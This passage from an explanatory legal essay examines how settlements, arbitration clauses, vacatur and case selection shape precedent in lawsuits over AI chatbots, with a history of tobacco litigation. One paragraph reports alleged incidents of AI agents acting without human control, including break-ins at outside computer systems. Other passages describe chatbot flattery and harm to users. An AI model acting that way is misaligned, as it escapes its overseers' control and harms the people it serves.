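A company can also keep disputes out of court by writing an arbitration clause into its terms of service, and many of these clauses make users give up class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers complained that AT&T had charged them about $30 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free. California law treated many bans on class actions in consumer contracts as unfair, but the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode that rule. Few people will arbitrate over $30, so a clause like AT&T's can end small claims altogether. Courts can overturn arbitrators' decisions only for narrow reasons such as fraud.

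Arbitration clauses work less well against the most serious claims about AI, because they generally bind only people who agreed to them, and children can usually cancel contracts they made. Even so, a Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had pushed her son's claim into arbitration, under terms that capped the company's liability at $100.

Where courts enforce arbitration clauses, the clauses change which plaintiffs judges see. Keller is an adult who accepted the terms of service, so a company could try to send her claim to an arbitrator. It could not easily do that to a bystander whom a chatbot user shot, or to a state government. Courts would then make the law on chatbots mostly in cases about deaths, injured children and violence against strangers, and would hear few claims from adults with moderate injuries. But a company may not want to enforce its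 clause if hundreds of users bring claims at once, because it may have to pay a separate arbitrator's fee for each.

Confidentiality can limit a settlement's effect on later cases, because the parties usually keep the amount secret and the next plaintiff may have to pay to collect the same evidence again. The lawyers who asked the San Francisco Superior Court to coordinate the ChatGPT suits estimated that they would need to question at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses for eight cases. A lawyer representing only Keller would probably turn the case down because of the expense. When one judge manages all the suits, the plaintiffs can share the evidence, and the others can still use it if one family settles.

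### Asking a court to erase its ruling

A party that has lost a case can try to erase the ruling by appealing, paying the winner to settle, and asking the appeals court to vacate, or cancel, the decision. Once paid, the winner often has no reason to object.

The Supreme Court restricted this in *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994). A bank had lost in the Ninth Circuit on a point of bankruptcy law, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear its appeal. The two sides then settled, and the bank asked the justices to vacate the Ninth Circuit's ruling, which they unanimously refused to do. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the bank had given up its appeal voluntarily, unlike a party whose case ends by accident before it can be heard. He treated precedent as valuable to the whole legal community, so the parties could not dispose of it by agreement. An appeals court may vacate a ruling after a settlement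 only in exceptional circumstances, and a settlement clause that provides for vacating the ruling does not qualify.

Scalia also rejected the argument that the practice would encourage settlement, reasoning that it would help parties settle after a ruling but might stop them settling earlier. Suppose a chatbot company has an even chance of obtaining a precedent worth $5 million to it or one that would cost it $20 million. It would lose $7.5 million on average by litigating, so it has a strong reason to settle before the ruling. If it could pay the winner an extra $2 million to have a bad precedent erased, it would gain $1.5 million on average and have a reason to litigate instead.

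The rule governs appeals courts, and trial judges have more freedom to vacate their own rulings. The Ninth Circuit held in *American Games v. Trade Products* (1998) that trial judges may do so after weighing the interests involved, even without exceptional circumstances. Vacating a trial ruling achieves less, because the ruling was never binding precedent and lawyers can still find it and borrow its reasoning. California has its own rule for state appeals, which would apply to appeals in the main group of ChatGPT suits. A state appeals court can grant a joint request to reverse a judgment only if it finds no reasonable possibility of harm to the public or to people outside the case. It must also find that the parties' reasons for the request outweigh any loss of public trust and the risk of discouraging settlement before trial.

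Parties can most easily avoid a precedent by settling before the court decides. Under a federal rule in force since December 2022, the court clerk must dismiss an appeal if all the parties sign an agreement to end it. A company that expects to lose after hearing the judges' questions at oral argument can therefore settle before they publish an opinion. Ross no longer has that option in its appeal against Thomson Reuters because the Third Circuit has already issued its opinion, and the court would have little reason to erase it if the two settled now.

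### The case against settlement

*Against Settlement* (1984), by the Yale law professor Owen Fiss, makes the best-known argument against relying on settlement. Fiss compared settlement to plea bargaining, in which a defendant may feel forced to accept a deal. A poorer party may settle because it lacks the information to predict what a court would do, needs the money at once or can't pay for a trial. The person who agrees may also lack real authority to speak for everyone affected, as when a lawyer settles on behalf of a large class. If the dispute resumes, the judge has no findings to work from when deciding whether to change the terms.

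Fiss's last objection bears most directly on precedent. He thought that judges are public officials whose job is to interpret the law and apply it to the world, and that parties who settle deprive them of the chance to do so. The parties may then get peace without anyone having done justice. Fiss objected mainly to settling cases where the parties were very unequal, groups or organisations were involved, a court would have to supervise the result, or the public needed an authoritative reading of the law. *Garcia* fits at least two of those descriptions.

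Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer replied in *For Reconciliation* (1985) that Fiss had wrongly assumed that justice comes from the state. They drew on religious traditions in which people do justice to one another by repairing a relationship, and turn to a judgment only if that fails. Their argument fits neighbours and families better than it fits a mother and a technology company with no relationship to repair. Carrie Menkel-Meadow offered a more practical defence in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995). She argued that disputes belong to the people who have them, and that a settlement can include things a court could not order. The mother in *Garcia* had no duty to spend years in litigation to give strangers a precedent.

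In the chatbot cases, how much one settlement hinders the development of precedent depends on who is left to raise the same question. Plaintiffs had brought dozens of other suits by the end of 2026, so the *Garcia* settlement delayed an appellate ruling but did not prevent one. A class settlement removes far more potential plaintiffs at once. Settlements also affect which facts courts rule on, a problem Fiss did not emphasise. Some court will eventually decide whether chatbot output is speech, and if companies settle with grieving parents and fight everyone else, it will decide in a case with less sympathetic facts.

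### Choosing a client, a claim and a court

Plaintiffs' lawyers can select cases too. The American model is the campaign against racial segregation by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and its lawyers, who began with law schools rather than primary schools. *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938) challenged a state that had no law school for Black students. *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950) concerned a separate law school that was plainly worse than the one for white students. By the time the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, it had precedents showing that separate education was unequal in practice, and it could take the final step of holding that separate schools were inherently unequal.

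AI companies' critics make similar choices. In an October press release, Tech Justice Law (2026), which calls itself a strategic litigation organisation, describes a new client's son, Mathias Habib, as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. It adds that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. Those facts would help rebut OpenAI's most likely defence, that something other than ChatGPT caused the death. Keller, who was taking psychiatric medication before she used a chatbot, would be a much less attractive client. A court ruling on the Habib case would learn little about whether chatbots harm people who are already ill, although they may be most at risk.

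A lawyer who wants a precedent also runs the risk that the client will settle, since American rules of professional conduct leave that decision to the client. Tech Justice Law and its partner, the Social Media Victims Law Center, brought *Garcia* and won the most important early ruling on chatbots, but the case settled before an appeals court could affirm the ruling.

One solution is a plaintiff who wants a ruling more than money. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They ask a San Francisco court for an order against the companies and claim no damages. A settlement would have to change how the companies develop AI, which would be expensive for them.

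The choice of law and court also helps the groups. California's unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws, so the groups need not show that a chatbot is a defective product. A judge decides such claims without a jury and can be asked to explain the decision in writing, which gives an appeals court reasons to review. In federal court, the groups would probably struggle to establish standing, because they are suing largely over disasters that have not happened. The California law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, but the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the practice it is suing over.

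The groups have no internal company documents yet, so they rely on what executives have said in public. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also cite Anthropic's November 2026 filing for its share offering, which warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The rest of the opening describes incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including break-ins at outside computer systems. This is a risky test case because the judge has to consider stopping an industry when no injured person is in the courtroom. If the groups lose, companies will cite the ruling against plaintiffs who ask for much less.

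### A model of chosen cases

In *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025) worked out how far a litigant could move the law just by choosing cases in a very simple court system. In their model, each case is a point whose position represents its facts. A higher court decides cases by a fixed rule. The lower court doesn't know that rule and sees only which past cases the higher court decided for plaintiffs and which for defendants. It infers its own rule from them, as a machine-learning system learns from labelled examples. A strategic litigator, who knows how both courts operate, brings cases to the higher court so that the lower court will decide as many future disputes as possible the way the litigator prefers.

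In the simplest version, cases lie along a line, and the lower court decides each new one the same way as the nearest precedent. Suppose the line runs from 0 to 100 and measures how dangerous a chatbot's design was. The higher court would hold the company liable at 60 or above, but it has decided only two cases so far, one at 20 that the plaintiff lost and one at 90 that the plaintiff won. The midpoint is 55, so lower courts rule for plaintiffs above 55.

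An advocacy group wants liability to begin at 40. It finds a client whose case is at 60, and she wins. The nearest precedents are now at 20 and 60, and the midpoint is 40, so lower courts will impose liability from 40 up, as the group wanted. The higher court would reject every claim between 40 and 60 if it heard one.

A company can do the same in reverse. It settles every claim between 60 and 90, so that no new plaintiff wins, and lets a case at 59 go to judgment, where the plaintiff loses. Lower courts then reject claims up to 74.5, including many that the higher court would have upheld.

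| What the higher court decides next | Lower courts rule for plaintiffs above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 |
| A plaintiff wins at 60 | 40 |
| A plaintiff loses at 59 | 74.5 |
| A plaintiff loses at 50 | 70 |
| A plaintiff loses at 50, then another wins at 60 | 55 |
| A plaintiff loses at 59 and another wins at 60 | 59.5 |

After the loss at 50, the group can't bring the line below 55, however well it chooses its later cases, because the higher court will never rule for a plaintiff below 60. Dutz and colleagues show more generally that a litigator who always picks the most helpful next case can make a mistake that no later case will repair. Choosing the best pair of cases each time doesn't solve the problem. In some of their examples, with more complicated rules, any single next case makes the lower court's rule worse, but several cases together produce exactly the rule the litigator wants.

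They also found that a litigator can benefit from losing. In one example, the lower court rules for plaintiffs in every case, the litigator wants defendants to win most cases, and the higher court disagrees with the litigator about every case. The litigator brings a case that it thinks the plaintiff should win, and the higher court rules for the defendant. With that ruling as its only precedent, the lower court starts ruling for defendants in every case, which is nearly what the litigator wanted.

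For a litigator who can only choose from existing disputes, Dutz and colleagues give a method that finds the best set, using computation that grows with the square of the number of available cases. They then let cases differ in several ways at once, such as the danger of the design and the age of the user, and let the lower court draw a straight boundary as far as possible from the nearest case on each side. The litigator can establish any achievable rule with only two new cases, one won and one lost, at equal distances from the desired boundary. To be achievable, the rule has to point in broadly the same direction as the higher court's, and older precedents must not stand in the way. In the example above, no earlier case may lie within 20 points of the desired line at 40, so the loss at 50 ruins the plan.

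The model is too simple to predict what real courts will do, as Dutz and colleagues acknowledge. Judges give reasons, and a court that ruled for a plaintiff at 60 could add that her case was barely strong enough. Lower courts would then know not to extend the ruling to 40. The litigator in the model also knows in advance how the higher court will rule and has no opponent bringing cases of its own. Such foresight is unrealistic in AI cases, since the two judges who decided *Kadrey* and *Bartz* disagreed about the law within two days of each other, in the same courthouse.

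The last row of the table, which adds an opponent, shows that if both sides bring their best cases, the lower courts end up very close to the higher court's own rule. Deliberate selection does the most harm when only one side can do it. A company can offer to settle any suit against it, while an advocacy group needs to find clients who will refuse those offers. The model also suggests that choices made now matter more than later ones, because there are still few precedents and each governs a wide range of facts.

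### The suits against OpenAI

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven suits against OpenAI, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. Eight days later they asked for a single judge to handle these suits and an earlier one by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine. In the petition, which the San Francisco Superior Court granted in February 2026, the lawyers wrote that they were investigating dozens of other possible claimants, so the first seven were a selection. Four of the seven were relatives of people who had died, including a boy of 17 and a man of 48, and three were adults who had survived. All the cases involved the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT and harm from April 2025 onwards.

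These choices keep attention on what the cases share. If a judge finds that GPT-4o's flattery or its memory of intimate details was a design defect, the finding will help every plaintiff in the group. The range of ages makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the problem is confined to children. Filing seven cases at once also kept a single weak case from being the first a judge considered. The lawyers say they aim to apply ordinary product liability law to technology companies. They said that the first suit against OpenAI had built largely on the Character.AI litigation, and the settlement of *Garcia* did not undo that preparation.

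They do not control all the cases. Tech Justice Law investigated the Raine suit and filed it with another firm, Edelson, but had left it by November. The Raines then opposed coordinating their suit, the first against OpenAI, with those filed months later, but it was coordinated and had to wait with them. There are now 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the paper still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question in the litigation.

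The petition also shows that coordinating cases can make a ruling less likely. The lawyers told the court that large groups of injury claims almost always settle through a coordinated proceeding or a class action, and that a single judge would press the parties to plan for mediation. An advocacy group that wanted a precedent might prefer to keep its best case separate, but a client who wants compensation may well do better by joining the coordinated cases.

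By contrast, the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 each filed in their own state's courts. They mainly accuse the company of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Five filed in the county that contains the state capital, while Arkansas, Nebraska and West Virginia filed elsewhere. Those three may have had ordinary reasons, but a state that can sue in any of several counties can also consider which judge and jury it would like. OpenAI will find it hard to move these suits to federal court, because a state is not a citizen of any state and so its suits don't qualify as disputes between citizens of different states.

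Counting Florida's earlier suit, nine state courts may consider similar claims. Suppose each has a 40 percent chance of ruling for the state on a new question, and the judges decide independently. The chance that at least one state wins is 99 percent, compared with 40 percent if a single judge decided for all nine. The chance that at least one loses is even higher. Separate suits would therefore almost guarantee that each side soon has a ruling to cite. In practice, the judges will read one another's opinions, so the first ruling may influence the rest, and OpenAI could settle with whichever state seems likely to win that first ruling.

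Families from Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where a gunwoman attacked a school in February 2026, filed seven federal suits in San Francisco. They say OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence and should have reported her, according to Michigan Public (2026).

A widow's suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University may matter most for the questions that *Garcia* left open. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal judge to dismiss it, arguing that the company could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported in October 2026. Any appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit, the court that would have heard *Garcia*.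 If that court reaches the speech question, the case will involve a killer who asked for help, instead of a child whom a chatbot encouraged to bond with it. The judges might well find OpenAI's argument easier to accept on those facts, and their rule could then govern suits by parents.

### Which case goes first

In a large group of suits, the choice of bellwether can affect what the others are worth. The February 2026 order coordinating the OpenAI suits set no method for choosing one. Judges elsewhere often let the parties share the choice. In the federal litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers, the passengers' lawyers proposed that the parties select ten plaintiffs and that each side then strike up to four (Uber and Plaintiffs' Co-Lead Counsel's *Joint Statement on the Bellwether Selection Process* (2024)). The ten had to come from cases the court had the power to try, since a federal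 judge managing suits from around the country normally can't hold trials in those that began elsewhere.

The way the ten are chosen affects how typical the remaining suits are. Suppose 33 suits are ranked by strength, from 1 for the weakest to 33 for the strongest, and both sides know the ranking. If each side picks five, the plaintiffs choose numbers 29 to 33 and the company chooses 1 to 5. Each side then strikes the other's four best picks, which leaves numbers 5 and 29. Their average is 17, the same as the whole group's, but neither suit is typical. If the court instead draws every third suit from number 3 to number 30, and each side strikes the four worst for it, numbers 15 and 18 remain, both close to the middle.

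Either method can fail if the company settles a chosen case just before trial, as Snap and TikTok did with KGM's. In the example where numbers 5 and 29 remain, the company could settle number 29 and try only number 5. A win there would lower the settlement value of the other 31 suits, most of which are stronger. A judge can discourage this by letting the plaintiffs name the replacement whenever the company settles a trial-ready case, or by preparing several cases at once so that another can begin immediately.

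## Tobacco: forty years of defence wins

A company can also protect itself by refusing to settle any suit. American cigarette makers did this from 1954, when smokers began to sue them, until the mid-1990s, and paid nothing to any smoker who sued. Their record is a useful test of what court rulings reveal about harm, because doctors answered the medical question independently. In 1964 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Anyone who judged cigarettes only by their makers' court record over the next thirty years would have thought them safe.

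### The record up to 1994

Douglas, Davis and Beasley date the three waves of smoking suits to 1954–1973, 1983–1992 and 1994 onwards in *Epidemiology of the third wave of tobacco litigation in the United States*. The journalist Myron Levin, in *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* (1987), put the number of suits in the first two waves at nearly 300, but a later count found 808 between 1954 and 1984. Fewer than 30 suits had reached trial by the late 1980s, according to the encyclopedia article *Tobacco Litigation Trials*. Douglas and his co-authors count only one verdict for a plaintiff in the first two waves, in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, and an appeals court overturned it.

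The companies boasted in 1987 that they had never lost a verdict or paid to settle any of the nearly 300 suits against them, but courts had decided very few of those suits. By Levin's figures, nearly 150 were still pending. Nearly 150 others had ended in the 1950s and 1960s, only about 10 or 15 of them with a verdict or a ruling for the industry. In most of the rest, the plaintiffs had given up.

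Most sick smokers never sued. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, a Los Angeles jury in a later case, *Bullock v. Philip Morris*, calculated that only one in 28,000 Californians with a disease caused by tobacco ever sues. The figure is rough, but even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, fewer than one in 200 would sue.

The judges who did rule in the first wave often did not have to decide whether smoking causes cancer. Most plaintiffs relied on implied warranty, under which courts treat every sale as including a promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use. These plaintiffs did not have to prove carelessness, but judges still refused to make companies pay for dangers that nobody could have foreseen. In a 1963 case against R.J. Reynolds, the Fifth Circuit wrote that a manufacturer insures its customers against foreseeable risks "but not against unknowable risks". Plaintiffs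 who alleged negligence had to show that the companies knew enough about the danger to act on it. Any proof of that was in the companies' own files, which nobody outside had seen.

### How the industry won

In the summer of 1988, Philip Morris's general counsel, Murray Bring, told the company's magazine that smokers had brought almost 200 suits in five and a half years and that the manufacturers had not "paid a penny to settle one". A company with millions of sick customers had good reason to consider how many other claims a settlement would attract. In the earlier example, if each settlement attracted $1 million of other claims, the company would settle with Keller if her chance of winning was at least 23.2 percent. If each attracted $20 million, her chance would have to be at least 99.2 percent.

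A defendant that refuses to settle risks letting strong claims reach a jury, so the cigarette companies also made their cases too expensive to finish. *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (Rabin, 1992) identifies these two policies as the industry's strategy in both waves of litigation. The policies reinforced each other because lawyers who work for a share of the winnings can usually expect most of their cases to settle, and those settlements pay for the cases they lose. Against a cigarette company, they would earn nothing unless they won at trial and kept the verdict through every appeal.

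The companies' lawyers deliberately made lawsuits expensive for plaintiffs. In April 1988 J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, wrote a memo to colleagues about nine California suits that the plaintiffs had dropped. He credited the company's aggressive use of discovery, which had made the cases extremely burdensome, particularly for lawyers who worked alone. Paraphrasing General Patton, he wrote that they had won not by spending all of Reynolds's money, "but by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his".

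The memo became public in *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1993), in which Judge Alfred Lechner of the federal district court in New Jersey decided whether a law firm could stop representing its client. Three New Jersey firms had agreed in 1983 to bring smoking suits together, and they filed eight. Over the next decade the plaintiffs questioned witnesses under oath for 107 days and the defendants for 292, including 22 days on one of the plaintiffs' experts. The firms reported about $1.2 million in expenses and more than $5 million in unpaid work.

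When a case did reach a jury, the defence argued that the smoker had chosen to smoke. Every pack had carried a warning since 1966, and company lawyers pointed to the millions of Americans who had quit. They used evidence from discovery to present the smoker as someone who took risks or behaved badly in other parts of life. The defence also argued that nobody had proved that smoking causes any disease, let alone this smoker's. In *Cipollone* it claimed that the plaintiff had a type of lung cancer unrelated to smoking, which EBSCO's *First Monetary Damages Are Awarded to the Estate of a Cigarette Smoker* calls an odd position for an industry that did not admit smoking caused any type.

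The two arguments are hard to reconcile. Richard Daynard, a law professor who ran a support group for plaintiffs' lawyers, told Levin it was a "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose defense", in which cigarettes were harmless and anyone who believed the companies about that deserved to die. When Levin asked a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds's parent company whether he was conceding that smoking is dangerous, the lawyer said he conceded only that people knew of "the claimed risks". Lawyers may argue inconsistent defences, and juries don't have to say which one persuaded them. A verdict for the company could therefore mean that jurors doubted the science, or that they accepted it and blamed the smoker.

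The companies also had evidence that plaintiffs lacked. By the 1960s, researchers at several companies had found that cigarette tar causes cancer in laboratory animals. In 1969, R.J. Reynolds's research director wrote to its legal department that he would remove research reports from the files once it became clear that defending lawsuits required it. AP reported the letter from a Minnesota courtroom nearly thirty years later, and noted that nothing the jury heard that day suggested the company had removed any reports.

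### *Cipollone v. Liggett*

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and developed lung cancer. In August 1983 she and her husband sued three cigarette companies in a New Jersey federal court. She died in 1984, and her family continued the suit.

The companies' best legal defence came from the warning label. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, adopted a rule requiring packs and advertisements to say that smoking may cause death from cancer. Before the rule took effect, Congress replaced it with a law requiring a milder label, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". Michael Pertschuk, who had worked on the law as a Senate aide, told Levin that the industry "basically wrote the statute". Galanter counted this kind of lobbying among a repeat player's advantages. Pertschuk also said that nobody in Congress had thought of affecting private lawsuits.

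The companies nevertheless argued pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. They said that letting juries punish them for inadequate warnings would in effect let each state write its own label. In 1986 the Third Circuit agreed, in an appeal heard before final judgment. The trial judge, H. Lee Sarokin, had ruled against the companies, and now had to bar claims that depended on their advertising and public statements after 1965.

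The trial took four months. In 1988 the jury rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy, but it found that before 1966 Liggett had failed to warn smokers and had broken promises in its advertising. It also found that Rose Cipollone had "voluntarily and unreasonably" encountered a known danger and was 80 percent responsible for her injuries, so her estate received nothing. The jury gave her husband $400,000 for his own losses, the first award by an American jury against a cigarette company over a smoker's illness. One press estimate put the defence costs at $75 million or more. The Third Circuit then upheld the pre-emption rulings and ordered a new trial on several other issues.

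In June 1992 the justices sorted the claims one by one in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992). The 1965 law only stopped legislatures and regulators from requiring different labels, so it did not block suits for damages. Congress had changed the wording in 1969, however, and barred any state "requirement or prohibition" about smoking and health in cigarette advertising or promotion. For the companies' conduct after that change, the results were:

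| What the plaintiff claimed | Could the claim go ahead? |
|---|---|
| Advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings | No |
| Advertising played down the official warning | No |
| The companies were careless in ways unrelated to advertising, such as testing | Yes |
| The companies broke express promises about safety | Yes |
| The companies lied about important facts | Yes |
| The companies conspired to mislead the public | Yes |

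Only four justices supported this division. Three others would have let all the claims go ahead, and two would have blocked them all.

The ruling gave the family more than the Third Circuit had, but less than five months later, on 4 November 1992, Rose Cipollone's son agreed to drop the case. The family faced a second trial, and the surviving claims were hard to prove because the lawyers would have had to show that particular lies or broken promises had led to her death. According to the law firm Budd Larner, preparing and trying the case the first time had cost about $500,000 in expenses and $2 million in working time, and the appeals had cost a further $150,000 and $900,000. The total was about $3.5 million, while the usual one-third fee on the verdict would have been $133,000. Plaintiffs also dropped four of the other seven New Jersey suits.

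The family had also lost the judge who knew the case best. In *Haines*, Sarokin had ruled that the companies could not keep certain research documents secret, because their lawyers had taken part in a continuing fraud. He called the industry "the king of concealment and disinformation". The Third Circuit agreed that the evidence could support his conclusion about fraud, but removed him from *Haines* for appearing partial. He then stepped down from the Cipollones' case too. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, he wrote that his rulings had come from a decade of evidence and not from bias.

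Budd Larner next asked to withdraw from *Haines*, arguing that any award was unlikely to cover its costs. Daynard could not find another lawyer to take over, even though the firm had offered to give up the money it had already spent. Lechner refused the request, writing that a firm which had accepted a share of the winnings had also accepted the risk of losing, and that the case would end without a lawyer. The country's leading plaintiffs' firm in tobacco litigation was still in court in 1993 only because a judge had ordered it to stay.

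### What changed after 1994

The New Jersey lawyers earned nothing from *Cipollone*, but they had forced the companies to hand over documents that nobody outside the industry had seen. In February 1994 the commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration relied mainly on one of them when he announced mounting evidence that cigarette makers controlled nicotine levels to satisfy addiction. Three days later ABC News broadcast a similar report. Someone then leaked internal papers from another company, Brown & Williamson, which had studied nicotine for years and withheld its findings on addiction. In April the heads of seven tobacco companies swore before Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

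Lawyers expected these men to look bad to a jury, and more than 50 firms formed a coalition to bring *Castano*, a class action on behalf of every addicted smoker in the country. According to *Tobacco Litigation Trials*, 60 firms pledged $100,000 each, about $6 million in all, which was roughly what the New Jersey firms had spent in money and time on eight cases over ten years. In 1996 the Fifth Circuit refused to let *Castano* continue as a national class action, so the lawyers filed class actions in nearly half the states. Almost all of these failed before trial. The coalition contributed more through its money and labour than through the legal rulings it won.

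State governments were much harder opponents. Mississippi sued in May 1994 to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, and Minnesota and others followed. The companies' favourite defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, lost much of its force because the states had made no such choice. The companies also couldn't easily wear down the states' lawyers. According to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking On Big Tobacco*, the states hired private firms that paid the expenses and bore the loss if the cases failed.

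The tobacco companies settled with four states separately and with the other 46 in November 1998. The larger agreement required them to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years, according to Nolo's *Tobacco and Cigarette Litigation*. The companies also accepted limits on advertising, including advertising aimed at children, and closed three industry organisations. They admitted no liability. Viscusi and Hersch describe the payments as the equivalent of a tax on each pack, which suggests that smokers paid much of the cost.

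The tobacco industry, which had never settled before, had now paid one of the largest settlements in history, although no appeals court had approved the states' main argument. That argument might well have failed. The US Justice Department brought its own suit in 1999, and the trial judge dismissed its claims for medical costs the next year. Unlike most settlements, Minnesota's gave later plaintiffs evidence, because it made about seven million internal documents public.

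Individual smokers began to win too. Douglas and his co-authors counted 75 cases that reached a verdict between 1995 and 2005, and plaintiffs won 31 of them (41 percent). When the paper was written, only seven of those 31 plaintiffs had been paid, for a total of $115 million. The first successful claim was unusual because the smoker had inhaled asbestos from a cigarette filter. The second, *Carter v. Brown & Williamson*, produced a $750,000 verdict in 1996 and was the first ordinary lung cancer case to survive every appeal.

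Better evidence probably explains more of this change than money does. HHS, the federal health department, observes that most of the individuals who won raised claims similar to those of the second wave, so new legal theories were not the main reason. The companies also still outspent the plaintiffs. Philip Morris's parent company spent $1.7 billion defending smoking cases from 2000 to 2004, and the industry averaged 2.4 times as many lawyers at depositions as the plaintiffs did. Douglas and his co-authors credit the internal documents and the testimony of former employees. Douglas had worked on the plaintiffs' side as a lawyer, and his co-author Davis as an expert witness, but the spending and staffing figures also support their explanation.

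But smoking had also become less common, and jurors may have come to dislike the companies for reasons unrelated to the documents. The number of suits also mattered. Daynard had predicted that the industry's tactics would stop working once there were many cases, because judges with crowded courts would set firm deadlines and the companies could no longer concentrate on a few opponents. By 2000, Philip Morris faced 3,385 individual suits.

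### The racketeering judgment and the Engle cases

The fullest judicial account of what the companies knew came from the Justice Department's suit. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had violated the civil provisions of the federal racketeering law. In an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, she found that they had lied about the effects of smoking, suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to keep people addicted. An appeals court had already ruled that the government could not take their profits, so she ordered the companies to publish corrections and to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar". The D.C. Circuit upheld her decision in part in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

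A Florida class action, *Engle*, had produced its own findings by then. The court divided the trial into phases, according to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*. In 1999, after nearly a year of evidence, jurors found that cigarettes were addictive and caused 20 diseases, and that the companies had conspired to hide this. The same jury later awarded the class $145 billion in punitive damages. In 2006 the Florida Supreme Court cancelled that award and ended the class action, but it kept most of the jury's findings and let class members use them in individual suits. About 8,000 people sued. They no longer had to prove that cigarettes are dangerous or that the companies had been negligent, only that smoking had caused their own illness and, if they alleged fraud, that they had relied on it.

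The courts therefore recognised the dangers of smoking very late. Doctors had published reports linking it to lung cancer before the first suit in 1954, and the Surgeon General confirmed the link ten years later. The first plaintiff's verdict in a conventional lung cancer case to survive appeal came in 1996, 32 years after the Surgeon General's report, and Kessler's judgment came 42 years after it. Other parts of government were also slow, and Congress had protected the industry in the same law that required the label. But officials did not need a court ruling to know that smoking was dangerous. Rabin's *Tobacco Control Strategies* (2015) credits the fall in smoking mostly to public information, clean-air rules and taxes, and ranks litigation among the less successful measures.

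### Harm or responsibility

The early juries may have believed that smoking kills and still thought that smokers should bear the losses themselves. The *Cipollone* verdict is good evidence for this reading, because the jury held Rose Cipollone 80 percent responsible for encountering a known danger, which it could not have done if it thought cigarettes were safe.

The difference between asbestos and tobacco verdicts is also hard to explain by how harmful the products were. Manville, the largest asbestos company, went bankrupt in the 1980s because of injury suits, while cigarette makers had yet to pay anything to plaintiffs. Levin noted medical studies suggesting that most asbestos workers with lung cancer would not have developed it if they had not also smoked. Courts were therefore making one industry pay for a disease that the other had helped to cause, often in the same person. Smokers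 had arguably accepted the danger knowingly, though, while the asbestos workers had not.

*Criminalizing Big Tobacco* (2018) argues that the campaign against the industry moved away from ordinary product liability and towards something closer to criminal law. On that account, plaintiffs began to win when they gave jurors a reason to blame the companies more than the smoker, and this had little to do with whether smoking causes cancer.

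But this reading only partly excuses the early verdicts, because whether a smoker is to blame depends on what she had heard about the risk, how hard it was for her to quit and what the companies had hidden from her. The *Cipollone* jurors had seen only a fraction of the documents Kessler later had when they rejected the fraud claims in 1988. They also judged Rose Cipollone's choice before the public knew that companies were adjusting nicotine levels with addiction in mind. Addiction is itself a medical harm, so the early jurors may have been wrong about the science of addiction as well as about the blame. Nobody can say how many would have decided differently, because most cases never reached a jury and most juries gave no reasons.

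The individual *Engle* suits come closest to separating harm from responsibility. The first *Engle* jury had already decided that cigarettes are addictive and cause disease, and later plaintiffs inherited those findings. Between 2009 and 2013 they won 71 of 105 trials, or 68 percent, compared with the 41 percent that plaintiffs won nationally in the decade to 2005. The inherited findings may not account for the whole gap, because the plaintiffs and courts were also different. The companies still won 34 trials, and the juries in those trials can't have been ruling that cigarettes are harmless.

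## Privacy: which injuries a court will hear

Courts recognised lung cancer as an injury when smokers sued, but people who sue over misuse of their personal data often fail to show an injury, because a company can collect, store or misread the data without costing them money and often without their knowing. A federal court will hear a claim only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Congress can't abolish this rule because it comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal judges to "Cases" and "Controversies". A judge who finds no standing dismisses the claim without deciding whether the defendant broke the law.

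### Three Supreme Court decisions

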